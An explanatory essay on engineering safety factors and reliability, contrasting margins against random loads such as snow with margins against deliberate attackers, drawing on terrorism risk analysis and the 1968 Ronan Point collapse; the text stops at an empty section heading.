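# Factors of safety and design margins against random loads and deliberate attack

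## How a margin protects against random loads

The load on a structure is the demand placed on it, and its resistance is the largest load it can bear before it fails. A factor of safety is the ratio of resistance to expected load, so a bridge that can hold 200 tonnes and is expected to carry 100 has a factor of safety of 2. A margin is any deliberate surplus of resistance over expected load, and it need not be a ratio. For example, air traffic controllers keep a minimum distance between aircraft. Makers of safes state how many minutes a safe will resist tools, cryptographers state how much computation it would take to break a key, and AI developers now claim a gap between what a model can do and the level of ability they would consider dangerous.

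The theory of margins developed around loads that vary by chance, such as snow, wind, traffic and the weight of people and furniture, and it has worked well against them. An attacker also loads a system, but chooses where, when and how heavily. How much a margin protects against an attack depends on which parts of the theory still hold when the load is deliberate.

### From one factor to several

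Builders added spare strength long before anyone put a number on it. According to Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest recorded use of "factor of safety" is in an 1858 engineering manual by W. J. M. Rankine, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension. These numbers came from judgement, and engineers revised them with experience. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, gives a British example. In the early twentieth century the factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0. In 1939, when steel was short, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. Engineers came to regard these lower values as reasonable, and after the war Britain settled on 1.7 for both cases.

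A single overall factor treats all loads alike, although some are harder to predict than others. An engineer can calculate the weight of a concrete floor to within a few per cent, while the heaviest snow of the year may be double the usual amount. Probabilistic methods became popular in the 1960s, but a full probability calculation for every beam was too much work for ordinary practice. The compromise was to use partial factors, which are separate factors for each kind of load and each material, larger where the uncertainty is larger. The statistics went into choosing these factors, so an engineer can apply them with simple arithmetic.

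Each partial factor acts on a characteristic value, a deliberately pessimistic figure taken from the distribution of the load or the strength. Sørensen (2002), in *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration*, gives the usual choices: for a material, the strength that only 5% of specimens fall below; for a permanent load, the median; for a variable load such as snow, the 98th percentile of the yearly maximum. The check is then

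R / γ_M ≥ γ_G · G + γ_Q · Q

where R, G and Q are the characteristic resistance, permanent load and variable load, and the γs are the partial factors. In the Eurocodes, the common European design standards, the recommended values are 1.35 for permanent and 1.5 for variable loads.

Suppose a beam of glued laminated timber has to carry a permanent load of 60 units and a characteristic snow load of 40. The design load is 60 × 1.35 + 40 × 1.5 = 141. The material factor for this timber is 1.25, so the characteristic resistance must be at least 176. That is the resistance of a poor beam, and an average one is stronger. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) assumes a 15% scatter in strength for laminated timber, which puts the average resistance at about 228. These modest allowances multiply to give an average beam 2.3 times the resistance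 that the unfactored loads require, and the snow load of 40 was already a pessimistic figure.

### Fitting a curve to snow and wind

The yearly maximum snow load exceeds its 98th percentile, the characteristic load, in 2% of years, or once in fifty years on average. Over a fifty-year life, the chance of at least one exceedance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, so most buildings will exceed their characteristic load at some point, and the partial factor has to cover the excess.

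To find the percentile, engineers take the highest reading from each year of a weather record, discard the rest and fit a distribution to what remains. The choice of distribution has a basis in theory. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and in a similar way the maxima of many independent quantities tend towards a small family known as extreme-value distributions. The simplest member is the Gumbel distribution, under which the probability that a year's maximum stays below x is

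F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − u)/a))

with u setting the position of the curve and a its spread. It is lopsided, with a long tail towards high values.

A site's yearly maximum load might average 100 units with a standard deviation of 30, which is in the middle of the range Sørensen calls typical for variable loads. The 98th percentile of the fitted Gumbel curve, the fifty-year load, is about 178. Multiplying by the partial factor of 1.5 gives a design load of 267, which the yearly maximum would exceed about once in 2,200 years under the same curve. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a 98th percentile of 162, only 9% lower, but under it the yearly maximum would exceed 267 only about once in 70 million years. The two curves therefore differ by a factor of more than 30,000 on how often the load would be enough to bring the roof down. Hansson describes the same problem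 with strength tests, where the data often cannot separate two candidate distributions that nearly coincide in the middle but differ in the tails.

American engineers recently redid this exercise for snow on a national scale. *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues, 2022) describes how the engineers fitted a more flexible extreme-value distribution, with a third parameter for the shape of the tail, at nearly 8,000 measurement sites. For the older maps, engineers had multiplied the fifty-year load everywhere by 1.6, a factor derived around 1980 from the average behaviour of eight locations. As a result, the safety margin varied from place to place. In Minneapolis snow piles up every winter, and an extreme winter is not enormously worse than a typical one. In Baltimore the snow usually melts between storms, but occasionally so much falls in a short time that the largest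 loads on record in the two cities are similar. The new method therefore raised Baltimore's factored ground snow load from 40 pounds per square foot (25 × 1.6) to 60. For the two metal buildings that the engineers priced, the change added about 1% to the total cost.

The maps are meant to support a target of roughly one failure in 30,000 years, but the snow records cover well under 150 years, and many cover less than 50. Any extrapolation beyond the records depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

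### The reliability index

Structural engineers measure how much protection a margin gives with the reliability index, written β. It is the mean surplus of resistance over load, divided by the standard deviation of that surplus. When load and resistance are independent and both follow normal distributions, a chapter on calibrating bridge codes from the National Academies Press gives it as

β = (mean resistance − mean load) / √(σ_R² + σ_L²)

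where σ_R and σ_L are the standard deviations of resistance and load. The structure fails when the surplus drops below zero, which is β standard deviations below its mean, so the failure probability is the area of a standard normal curve below −β.

If the load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the resistance has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, the factor of safety is 2. The mean surplus of resistance over load is 100 and its standard deviation is √(400 + 400) ≈ 28.3, so β, the ratio of the two, is about 3.5. The failure probability is then about 1 in 5,000.

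If the engineer was wrong about the scatter of the load and its standard deviation is really 40, the structure and the mean load of 100 are unchanged, so the factor of safety is still 2. But the standard deviation of the surplus is now √(400 + 1,600) ≈ 44.7, β falls to about 2.2, and the failure probability rises to about 1 in 80. Getting back to 1 in 5,000 would require a mean resistance of about 258, a factor of nearly 2.6. An engineer can therefore infer little about the risk of failure from a factor of safety without knowing the spread of the load.

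Real loads and strengths are seldom normally distributed, and when they aren't, engineers usually estimate the probability of failure by simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a random load and a random resistance from their distributions and checks whether the load exceeds the resistance. The National Academies Press chapter advises continuing until at least ten failures have occurred, which takes about 50,000 draws if the failure probability is 1 in 5,000.

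### What the codes aim for, and whether they get there

ASCE 7-22, the American national standard for loads, sets a target reliability index of 3.0 for ordinary buildings where failure would be ductile, meaning that the member bends and gives warning before it breaks. Maguire and colleagues translate this into a failure probability of 3 in 100,000 a year. For buildings in the next risk category up, the target is 1.25 in 100,000 a year, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2022). These figures are for the failure of a single member. For earthquakes, the standard aims at a 1% chance of collapse in fifty years, or about 2 in 10,000 a year. This probability is higher than those for a single member, even though collapse is much worse.

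The Eurocodes use a central target of 3.8 for the reliability index over fifty years, which means a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000 over that period. Formichi (2025), who chairs the committee responsible for the new edition, notes in *EN 1990 'Eurocode'* that national authorities make the final choice of target. Sørensen warns that an index depends closely on the statistical models behind it, and that where those models contain much subjective judgement, the index is useful only for comparison. The difference between 3.8 and 3.0 therefore does not prove that European buildings are some twenty times safer.

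There are two ways to set such targets. The first is economic. Extra strength costs money but lowers the expected loss from failure, so the best design is the one at which the last euro spent on strength saves one euro of expected loss. The recommendations that Sørensen cites follow this logic, with yearly indices from 3.1, where failure would do little harm and safety is expensive, to 4.7, where failure would do great harm and safety is cheap. The second is to compute the index of existing structures that have performed well and require new ones to match it. In practice, code writers rely heavily on the second.

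Köhler and colleagues tested whether designs that follow the new Eurocodes meet the codes' target reliability index of 3.8. They took 810 design cases covering steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations under various mixtures of load, sized each one exactly as the code requires, and then calculated its reliability from the full probability distributions. The code offers each country three rules for combining loads. Under the simplest, the weighted average index was 3.74, close to the target. Under the other two, which allow some reductions, it was 3.51 and 3.48. An index of 3.48 corresponds to a failure probability about three and a half times the target.

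The spread around the average is more troubling. Under the simplest rule, the reliability index ranged from 2.4 to 4.5 in individual cases, which means a failure probability between about 1 in 120 and about 1 in 300,000 over fifty years, although all the designs comply with the same code. Much of this spread comes from using one factor of 1.5 for every variable load. When Köhler and colleagues gave each load its own factor, the best fit was 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for the weight of occupants and contents, with a lower factor of 1.19 for permanent loads. This reduced the standard deviation of the index from 0.46 to 0.24.

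The code committee did not adopt those numbers. Formichi quotes the reasons from a 2024 background report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre: the theoretical basis is open to question, the track record shows no urgent need, and the economic consequences could be large. Köhler and colleagues themselves report no evidence of higher failure rates after some twenty years of the first Eurocodes. That is reassuring about the average building but weaker evidence about the least safe buildings, since full design loads are rare and twenty years is short. The committee was in effect trusting the record of standing buildings over the calculation, which is defensible in this field.

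### Errors that have no probability

If a factor of safety is only a rough substitute for a failure probability, the obvious step is to design for the probability directly. Alfred Freudenthal's *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1961) made an early case for this. Load and resistance both vary, so their ratio varies too, and Freudenthal argued that no single value of the ratio has engineering significance except as a marker of where the distribution lies. He concluded that the probability of failure should replace the factor as the only rational measure of safety. The worked example above supports his argument.

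Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of technology, and several colleagues have argued that this leaves out half of the safety factor's purpose. Hansson writes that, according to standard accounts in structural mechanics, safety factors compensate for five things: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Only the first two vary by chance, with a distribution that one could hope to estimate. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and it is hard to see how a calculation could allow for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

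Hansson describes a ship that a probabilistic analysis has shown to be practically unsinkable. According to the same analysis, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer would install them anyway, because the analysis might be wrong. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, extend the point to 24 principles of safety engineering, including safety reserves. They argue that such practices make better sense once we distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that safety factors and probabilistic design complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure, but in most applications it cannot provide an objective probability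 of failure.

Vrouwenvelder defends the probabilistic approach in *Reliability based structural design*, holding that Bayesian methods, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief, can in principle account for all the uncertainties involved, including ignorance. Engineers already do some of this routinely. Köhler and colleagues assign a scatter of 26% to the wind-load model itself and 14% to the strongest wind in fifty years, so in their calculation the model is more uncertain than the wind. Including model uncertainty in this way covers much of the third item on Hansson's list.

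A margin does less to protect against unforeseen events and human error. Vrouwenvelder acknowledges that present practice still relies on other concepts such as robustness, the ability of a structure to suffer an unforeseen event without damage out of proportion to the cause. The need for robustness became clear after a gas explosion, a load outside the code of the day, brought down one corner of the Ronan Point tower in London in 1968. Formichi notes that the new Eurocode makes no allowance for gross human errors and leaves them to checking and inspection.

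*Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, a debate paper by a supporter of probabilistic codes, concedes that the numbers rest partly on convention. It observes that the formal cost of failure can differ by several orders of magnitude between two code formats that are about equally justifiable, and calls for a standard format for that reason. This seems to favour Hansson, since a probability that changes so much with the choice of format does not measure how often buildings fall down.

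But engineers also have to choose the size of a factor of safety, and they have mostly relied on the record of past structures. If a factor of 1.7 has worked for decades, it has been large enough to cover the usual errors in theory and workmanship as well as the usual snow loads. Code writers who tune their partial factors to match the reliability of those older structures keep that protection without having to estimate the probability of such errors. This probably explains why the two camps disagree sharply on principle but end up with similar beams. The protection depends on a long record of similar structures under similar loads.

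### Loads that do not depend on weakness

All of these calculations assume that load and resistance are independent. The formula for β adds their variances, and the simulations draw the two values separately. In general, the variance of the surplus is σ_R² + σ_L² − 2ρσ_Rσ_L, where ρ is the correlation between resistance and load. If weak structures tended to receive heavy loads, ρ would be negative. In the original example, setting ρ = −0.5 raises the failure probability from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 500, even though the means, the standard deviations and the factor of safety stay the same.

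For natural loads, it is a good assumption that the load does not depend on hidden defects in the structure, such as a cracked weld, a missing bolt or a bar that a contractor set in the wrong place. Wind and snow loads do depend on a building's shape, but the shape is on the drawings, so the designer can calculate its effect in advance. ASCE 7-22, for example, has a revised method for working out how much snow drifts against a parapet. The distribution of loads can also shift over time, and the new Eurocodes allow for a changing climate, as Germany's building-technology institute DIBt points out, but a heavier winter adds load to strong and weak roofs alike. A snowstorm puts the same weight on a roof with a cracked weld as on the sound roof next door. For the weak roof to fail, an unusually heavy load has to fall on it by coincidence, and the 1 in 5,000 is the probability of that coincidence.

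## Why an attacker gets more from the same weakness than chance does

Someone who wants a roof to fall can look for a cracked weld instead of waiting for heavy snow to land on one. The load then depends on the resistance, because the attacker puts it where the resistance is low, so the 1 in 5,000 figure no longer applies.

An attacker can choose the place of a load (which column, which building), its size, and its kind (a blast, a fire, a saw). Choosing the moment works like choosing the place, because a few nights a year when a guard post is weak are like a few weak points in a structure. These choices reduce a margin by very different amounts. The effect of choosing the place is the easiest to calculate, and under good conditions it is surprisingly small.

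### The weakest of many points

Suppose a blow could land on any of N points, whose strengths vary independently, and let F(x) be the probability that a given point is weaker than x. A blow of size x that lands at random breaks the point it hits with probability F(x). An attacker who knows every strength hits the weakest point instead, and fails only if all N points can bear the blow. That has probability (1 − F(x))^N, so the attacker succeeds with probability

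1 − (1 − F(x))^N

which is close to N × F(x) while that product is small.

The formula comes from the study of materials. Leonardo da Vinci noticed that long wires carry less weight than short ones (Alava, Nukala and Zapperi, 2009, *Size effects in statistical fracture*). The usual explanation is that a longer wire is more likely to contain a weak spot. Waloddi Weibull (1951), in *A Statistical Distribution Function of Wide Applicability*, derived the formula for a chain, which fails as soon as one link does.

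A weight hung from a chain pulls on every link at once, so a random load reaches the weakest link as surely as an attacker's would, and the engineer has to allow for that link anyway. An attacker gains from choosing the place only when the load is local, like a truck hitting one column, because a random truck will usually hit a column of ordinary strength.

Suppose that strengths follow a normal distribution with mean 200 and standard deviation 20, and that the blow is 130. The mean is 3.5 standard deviations above the blow, so the reliability index is 3.5, about the same as in the earlier example. A random point fails with probability 0.00023. The weakest of 1,000 points fails with probability 0.21, and the weakest of 10,000 fails with probability 0.90. The weakest of 1,000 points typically has a strength of about 136, just above the blow, and the weakest of 10,000 typically has a strength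 of about 124, just below it.

A modest increase in mean strength can offset the advantage of an attacker who knows every weak spot. To bring the attacker's chance against 1,000 points back to 0.00023, the builder has to cut each point's failure probability by a factor of 1,000, to about 1 in 4 million. If strengths follow a normal curve, the mean must then be 5.04 standard deviations above the blow instead of 3.5, so it has to rise from 200 to 231, or about 15%. For 10,000 points it has to rise by 20%. These figures assume that the scatter stays at 20. If it grows in proportion to the strength, the increase for 1,000 points is 31%. The increases are modest because the normal curve has a thin tail, with almost no points five standard deviations below the mean.

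An attacker gains more from choosing where to strike if the strengths of the points are independent. If one contractor poured all the concrete from one batch, the strengths vary together and the attacker gains less by choosing among them, although a bad batch leaves every point weak.

### Fat tails and unknown tails

The cheap repair depends on the shape of the lower tail. The distribution that Weibull proposed, in its simplest form, is

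F(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/x₀)^m)

where x₀ sets the scale and the exponent m describes how tightly the strengths cluster. At m = 20 the standard deviation is about 6% of the mean, and at m = 5 it is about 23%. For small x, F(x) is roughly (x/x₀)^m, which shrinks much more slowly than the tail of a normal curve.

Putting this into the formula for the weakest of N points gives another Weibull distribution with the same m and a smaller scale, x₀ × N^(−1/m). With 1,000 points, the attacker faces a strength lower by a factor of 1.4 if m is 20, and by a factor of 4 if m is 5. To cancel the advantage, the builder has to multiply the strength of every point by that factor. For 10,000 points, the factors are 1.6 and 6.3.

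Some of that difference comes from the wider scatter at m = 5, but the shape of the tail also matters. At m = 12 the standard deviation is about 10% of the mean, as in the normal example. If the mean is 200, a blow of 130 breaks a random point with probability 0.0034 and the weakest of 1,000 points with probability 0.97, compared with 0.21 for the weakest point under the normal curve. Offsetting the attacker's choice of point takes a 78% increase in strength, compared with 31% for the normal curve when its scatter also grows in proportion. An engineer who had measured only the mean and standard deviation could not tell which distribution applied.

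*Average yielding and weakest link statistics in micron-scale plasticity* (2013) reports Weibull exponents between 4.0 and 20.4 for the stress at which tiny specimens deform by a given amount, depending on their size, orientation and proportions. Both m = 5 and m = 20 are therefore within the range reported for real materials, though columns and welds may behave differently from such small specimens.

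Sometimes the weakest pieces are stronger than either curve predicts. Weibull took 389 routine strength tests of a Bofors steel and found that his distribution fitted them well, while the normal distribution fitted badly. His fitted curve had a minimum strength of 38.6 kg/mm², against a mean of about 45.5. If that minimum is real, no attacker can find a piece more than about 15% below average, however many they examine, and a margin larger than that removes any advantage from choosing where to attack. But the minimum is inferred from the fitted curve, and Weibull himself doubted whether it made sense to speak of the "correct" distribution for such data.

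Alava and colleagues note that for large N the result depends on the low tail of the strength distribution, which is hard to sample in experiments. They also doubt the assumption of independence for many materials, because cracks affect the stress around one another. *Fracture strength of disordered media* (2011) concludes that extreme value theory does not adequately describe the low-strength tail. Engineers have the same trouble with the upper tail of snow loads, but an attacker makes the problem worse. The engineer in the example needs to know F(x) down to about 1 in 4,000 for random blows, but down to 1 in 4 million if an attacker can choose among 1,000 points, which is too rare to measure by testing columns.

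Human error can also fatten the tail. If one point in 10,000 is missing a bolt and has half its proper strength, the probability of failure under a random blow rises only from 0.00023 to about 0.00033. The effect is much larger for the builder who raised the mean strength to 231 to protect 1,000 points from an attacker. A point with a missing bolt now has a strength of about 115, still less than the blow, so the attacker's chance of success is about 9% instead of the intended 0.02%. Finding the missing bolts would help much more than adding another 15% to the strength.

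### Attackers who can inspect only some of the points

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows the strength of every point. An attacker who can inspect only k points, and then hits the weakest of them, succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − F(x))^k. In the normal example, with the original mean of 200, that is 0.2% for 10 inspections, 2.3% for 100, 21% for 1,000 and about 50% for 3,000. While this probability is small, doubling the number of inspections roughly doubles it, so making inspection slower or riskier lowers the attacker's chance of success nearly in proportion to the reduction in inspections.

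Poor measurements by the attacker also help the defender. If the attacker examines all 1,000 points, but with an error as large as the true scatter in their strength, the point that looks weakest is often an ordinary one the attacker misjudged. The attacker's chance of success falls from 21% to about 5%.

However, an attacker can identify some weaknesses without inspecting a building, because they follow from the design. Designs that comply with the same Eurocode rules differ widely in reliability, and anyone who knows the code can work out which types of building are least reliable. The average reliability index of 3.74 fairly summarizes the safety of the whole building stock under random loads, but for an attacker who can choose among buildings, the relevant figure is closer to the minimum of 2.4.

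### Choosing the size and the kind

Heavier natural loads are rarer, and engineers can estimate how much rarer from records. The size of a deliberate load depends instead on what the attacker is willing and able to bring. In the normal example, a blow of 160 is only 23% heavier than one of 130, but it raises the failure probability of a random point about a hundredfold, to 0.023. An attacker with a blow of 160 who knows 100 points succeeds with probability 0.90, the same as an attacker with a blow of 130 who knows 10,000. A heavier blow can therefore substitute for knowledge, so a builder needs to allow for the size of the blow as well as the attacker's choice of where to strike.

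An attacker may also change the size of the attack in response to the defence. The 9/11 Commission wrote that "the terrorists analyze defenses. They plan accordingly." Zhuang and Bier (2007) start from that observation in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*. Earlier models mostly gave the attacker a yes-or-no choice, but theirs lets the attacker decide how much effort to put in. They found that stronger defences can make an attacker put in more effort, to make up for the lower chance of success, or less, because the attack is no longer worth the effort.

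Both effects appear in a simple case that fits their assumptions. Suppose the attacker succeeds with probability a/(a + d), where a is the attacker's effort and d the defender's, and success is worth 100 to the attacker, in the same units as effort. The attacker's best effort is √(100d) − d. Against a defence of 4, the attacker spends 16 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender raises d to 25, the attacker raises a to 25 and succeeds 50% of the time. If the attacker's effort had stayed at 16, the success rate would have been 39%, so a calculation with a fixed load overstates the benefit of the added defence. At a defence of 64, the attacker's effort falls back to 16 and the success rate to 20%, and at 100 the attacker gives up. Zhuang and Bier offer their model for qualitative insight, since the quantities in it are hard to estimate for any real attacker. But it does show that a moderate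 margin can lead the attacker to apply a heavier load, and that a large one can deter the attack altogether.

The attacker's choice of the kind of load is even harder to cover with a margin, because a design can resist one kind well and another poorly. Suppose a door can withstand three times the force of any ram the attacker could carry, but only half the heat of a cutting torch the attacker could bring instead. The door's factor of safety against this attacker is 0.5, and tripling its resistance to rams would not change that. In general, the factor of safety is the lowest ratio of resistance to available load across all the kinds of attack open to the attacker. The designer may not have thought of some of these kinds, and cannot fit a distribution to those because there is no record of them.

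### Where to spend on protection

A defender should divide a limited budget among several sites differently when the threat is an attacker rather than chance. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved both problems for the same simple model in *Nature plays with dice*. They found that the defender should concentrate the money where it prevents the most expected damage if the threat is random, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is a strategic attacker. Neither answer matches the common practice of dividing the money in proportion to some measure of risk.

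*Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) restates the model. A hit on an unprotected site i does damage b_i, and each unit of money spent there reduces the damage by a_i until it reaches zero. Suppose that site A would suffer damage of 100 if unprotected, and each unit spent there reduces this by 2. Site B would suffer 60, and each unit spent there reduces this by 3. The budget is 40 units, and a storm is equally likely to hit either site.

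Against the storm, each unit of money prevents more damage at B, so the defender spends 20 units there, enough to prevent all damage at that site, and the other 20 at A. An attacker will pick whichever site offers more damage, so the defender should make the possible damage equal at both by spending 32 units at A and 8 at B.

| Spending at A and B | Damage if A is hit | Damage if B is hit | Average in a storm | Damage the attacker can choose |
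|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 (best against chance) | 60 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 32 and 8 (best against an attacker) | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 25 and 15 (in proportion to damage) | 50 | 15 | 32.5 | 50 |

The plan that is best against storms leaves the attacker a target worth 60. The plan that is best against attackers increases the loss in an average storm by 6 but reduces the loss in an attack by 24. To choose between the plans, a defender who expects both storms and attacks needs some idea of how likely an attack is.

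Levelling works as long as there are few enough sites for the budget to make a difference. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (Bier and Gutfraind, 2019) defines a system's defensibility as the value that a given amount of protection saves, divided by the system's full value. In the paper's simplest case, protection is perfect and an attack destroys whatever unprotected asset it hits. If a defender can protect one of ten assets worth 1 each, a random attack has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting the protected asset, so the protection saves 0.1 on average and defensibility is 0.01. An attacker who can see the protection hits one of the other nine, so defensibility is zero.

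With one asset worth 5 and five worth 1, the comparison reverses. An attacker bent on damage would destroy the asset worth 5. Protecting it forces them to settle for 1, which saves 4 out of 10. Against a random attack, the same protection saves only 0.83 on average. So hardening a site can be worth more against an attacker than against chance, provided that the next-best target is much less valuable. Otherwise, the money is largely wasted. Bier and Gutfraind cite earlier work by Bier on electricity grids, which found that hardening even a significant share of the system did not greatly reduce the power lost to an intelligent attack. They regard knife and car attacks as virtually unstoppable for the same reason, because there is always another undefended target, and suggest deterrence or emergency response instead.

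### The dispute over attack probabilities

A calculation that weighs storms against attacks needs a probability for the attack. Whether anyone can supply one became a practical question in the United States after a 2004 presidential directive required regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons. The Department of Homeland Security based its first assessment, due in 2006, on probabilistic risk analysis, which engineers use for accidents in complex systems. A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment and objected. It wanted models in which terrorists observe the defences and choose whatever best serves their aims, so that the model calculates the probabilities of attack instead of taking them as inputs.

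Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the department's approach. They start from a common formula,

Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C

where P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S|A) the probability that it succeeds if someone attempts it, and C the damage if it does. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, so that an intelligence analyst can state one even about a single decision by a secretive group. Numbers are also clearer than words. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of its authors later put the odds at 65 to 35 in favour, while the State Department had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. The authors turned out to have had odds in mind from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

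Ezell and colleagues recommend that analysts account for adaptive attackers by estimating the probabilities for the present defences and revising them whenever the defences change. They see "no fundamental difference" between this and conditioning a probability on the facts about a natural hazard. They add that the defender often cannot tell whether the attacker has noticed a new defence.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that attackers differ fundamentally from random loads such as snow, because attackers may know the defender's estimates and may know things that the defender doesn't. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker learns of the ranking, he might avoid the top two because he expects the defender to have prepared for them, avoid the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, and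 carry out the third. The attacks that the experts considered most likely would then have a probability of zero. Another attacker might trust the experts and attempt whatever they rank as most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking, even a random one, would prove correct.

The record of past attacks can also mislead. In another of their invented examples, attacks of type A succeeded in 505 of 1,100 attempts (46%) and attacks of type B in 110 of 1,011 (11%), so a defender would probably harden the targets of type A. But the attackers know that some of the teams were elite and others ordinary. Elite teams succeeded in 500 of 1,000 attempts at A and 10 of 11 at B. Ordinary teams succeeded in 5 of 100 at A and 100 of 1,000 at B. Both kinds of team did about twice as well at B, and A has the higher overall rate only because the elite teams mostly attempted A. Hardening A would push attackers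 towards B, where they succeed more often. Structural engineers can learn from the record of standing buildings because no one chose which buildings the weather would test. In this example the attackers chose their targets, so the record reflects their choices as much as the strength of the defences.

The main example is a choice between defences. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, reducing its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, reducing the death toll of either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed and does not care how many die. B looks like the better plan for the attacker, so the obvious choice for the defender is to prepare heavily for B.

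Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 it will, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which works 30% of the time. Preparing only for B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Preparing only for B, the obvious choice, is worse because it defends against the attack that looks best to the attacker now, and the attacker will know more when choosing.

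The obvious choice does better in this example than it otherwise might, because the attacker never reacts to the defence. Suppose instead that the attacker cannot do research but wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender prepares only for B, the attacker switches to A and kills 300,000 people on average. If the defender splits the effort, the attacker stays with B and kills 120,000.

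Ezell and his colleague Andrew Collins objected in a letter that toy examples do not prove that the alternative methods would work at full scale, and that intelligence analysts already take into account what terrorists know. Brown and Cox reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts cannot take into account knowledge they don't have. They are right on both points, but the counterexample refutes less than they suggest. The figure of 576,000 itself comes from an ordinary probability calculation. An analyst who knew that the attacker could test plan B would assign probabilities of 0.6 to B and 0.4 to A, and the usual methods would then recommend splitting the defence. The analyst in the example goes wrong by leaving out the attacker's research, which Brown and Cox accept can be modelled.

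Rios and Rios Insua take roughly this middle course in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. The defender writes down a probability distribution over what the attacker might want and believe, then works out the attacker's best choice in each case to get a probability for each attack. This avoids game theory's usual assumption that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which is hardly realistic for terrorists. But the attacker's choice may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender will do, which depends on what the defender thinks of the attacker, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain for as many steps as the defender has information for, and assign a deliberately vague distribution at the last one.

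If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. If an attacker who finds that both plans would work chooses A, the expected deaths in their example are as follows:

| What the attacker can test in advance | Prepare only for B | Split the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B | 180,000 | 144,000 |
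| Both plans | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Under this rule, the defender should split the effort. Splitting it results in 60,000 more deaths on average if the attacker can test neither plan, and 198,000 fewer if the attacker can test both.

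## Ronan Point, 1968: a small explosion and a large collapse

An accidental load can also, by bad luck, land where a structure is least able to bear it. This happened on 16 May 1968 at Ronan Point, a block of council flats in east London that was barely two months old. It had 22 storeys of flats on a concrete podium, but no frame of beams and columns. The builder, Taylor Woodrow-Anglian, had stacked large factory-made concrete panels, so the structural walls on each floor carried every storey above.

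Gas leaked into flat 90, in the south-east corner of the 18th floor. According to Building's *What went wrong and why* (1968), a public inquiry traced the leak to a faulty nut on the cooker hose. At about 5.45 a.m. the tenant, Ivy Hodge, struck a match to make tea, and the gas exploded. The blast blew out the outer walls of the kitchen and living room, which carried no load, and the load-bearing flank wall at the end of the building. The flank wall had supported that corner of the 19th floor, which now fell, followed by the walls and floors above it. The debris broke through one floor after another down to the podium.

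*Abnormal Loading on Buildings and Progressive Collapse* (Somes, 1973) reports four dead and 17 injured. The toll could have been far worse, but below the 16th floor only the living rooms fell, while most tenants were still in their bedrooms, and only one of the four flats directly above the explosion was occupied. Some sources count five deaths because one of the injured died later, as Pearson and Delatte (2005) explain in *Ronan Point Apartment Tower Collapse and its Effect on Building Codes*. On the day of the collapse, the Home Secretary reported three dead and 11 injured, with some tenants still missing, according to Hansard (1968), the record of British parliamentary debates.

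### The wall and the blast

Webb (2017), an architect who campaigned for the tenants of such blocks, reports that a full-size test for the inquiry broke the joint between flank wall and floor at 1.8 pounds per square inch. This is about 12 kilopascals (kPa), or the weight of 1.2 tonnes pushing on each square metre of wall. Two days after the collapse, engineers at the National Building Agency, a government advisory body, had calculated a lower figure, about 10 kPa. The joints relied largely on friction, so a wall's resistance to a sideways push depended on the weight pressing down on it, and the wall of flat 90 had only four storeys above it.

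The pressure of the blast is less certain. A trial judge later put it at the equivalent of a steady 84 kPa, according to the Building Research Establishment's *The structure of Ronan Point and other Taylor Woodrow–Anglian buildings* (1985), and the appeal judgment called the explosion unusually violent for a home. Webb calls it small. Gas explosions in buildings rarely exceed 20 kPa, because the windows break and let the gas escape. Even 20 kPa is well above the 12 kPa that broke the joint, so an explosion much weaker than the judge's estimate could have removed the wall.

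The size of the blast also had little to do with how far the collapse spread. The Building Research Establishment explains that the explosion knocked out the wall, and the weight of the building then supplied the energy for the rest of the collapse. About 9% of the building fell. Engineers call it a progressive collapse when a local failure spreads until a large part of the structure falls, out of proportion to the cause.

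### Why meeting the code was not enough

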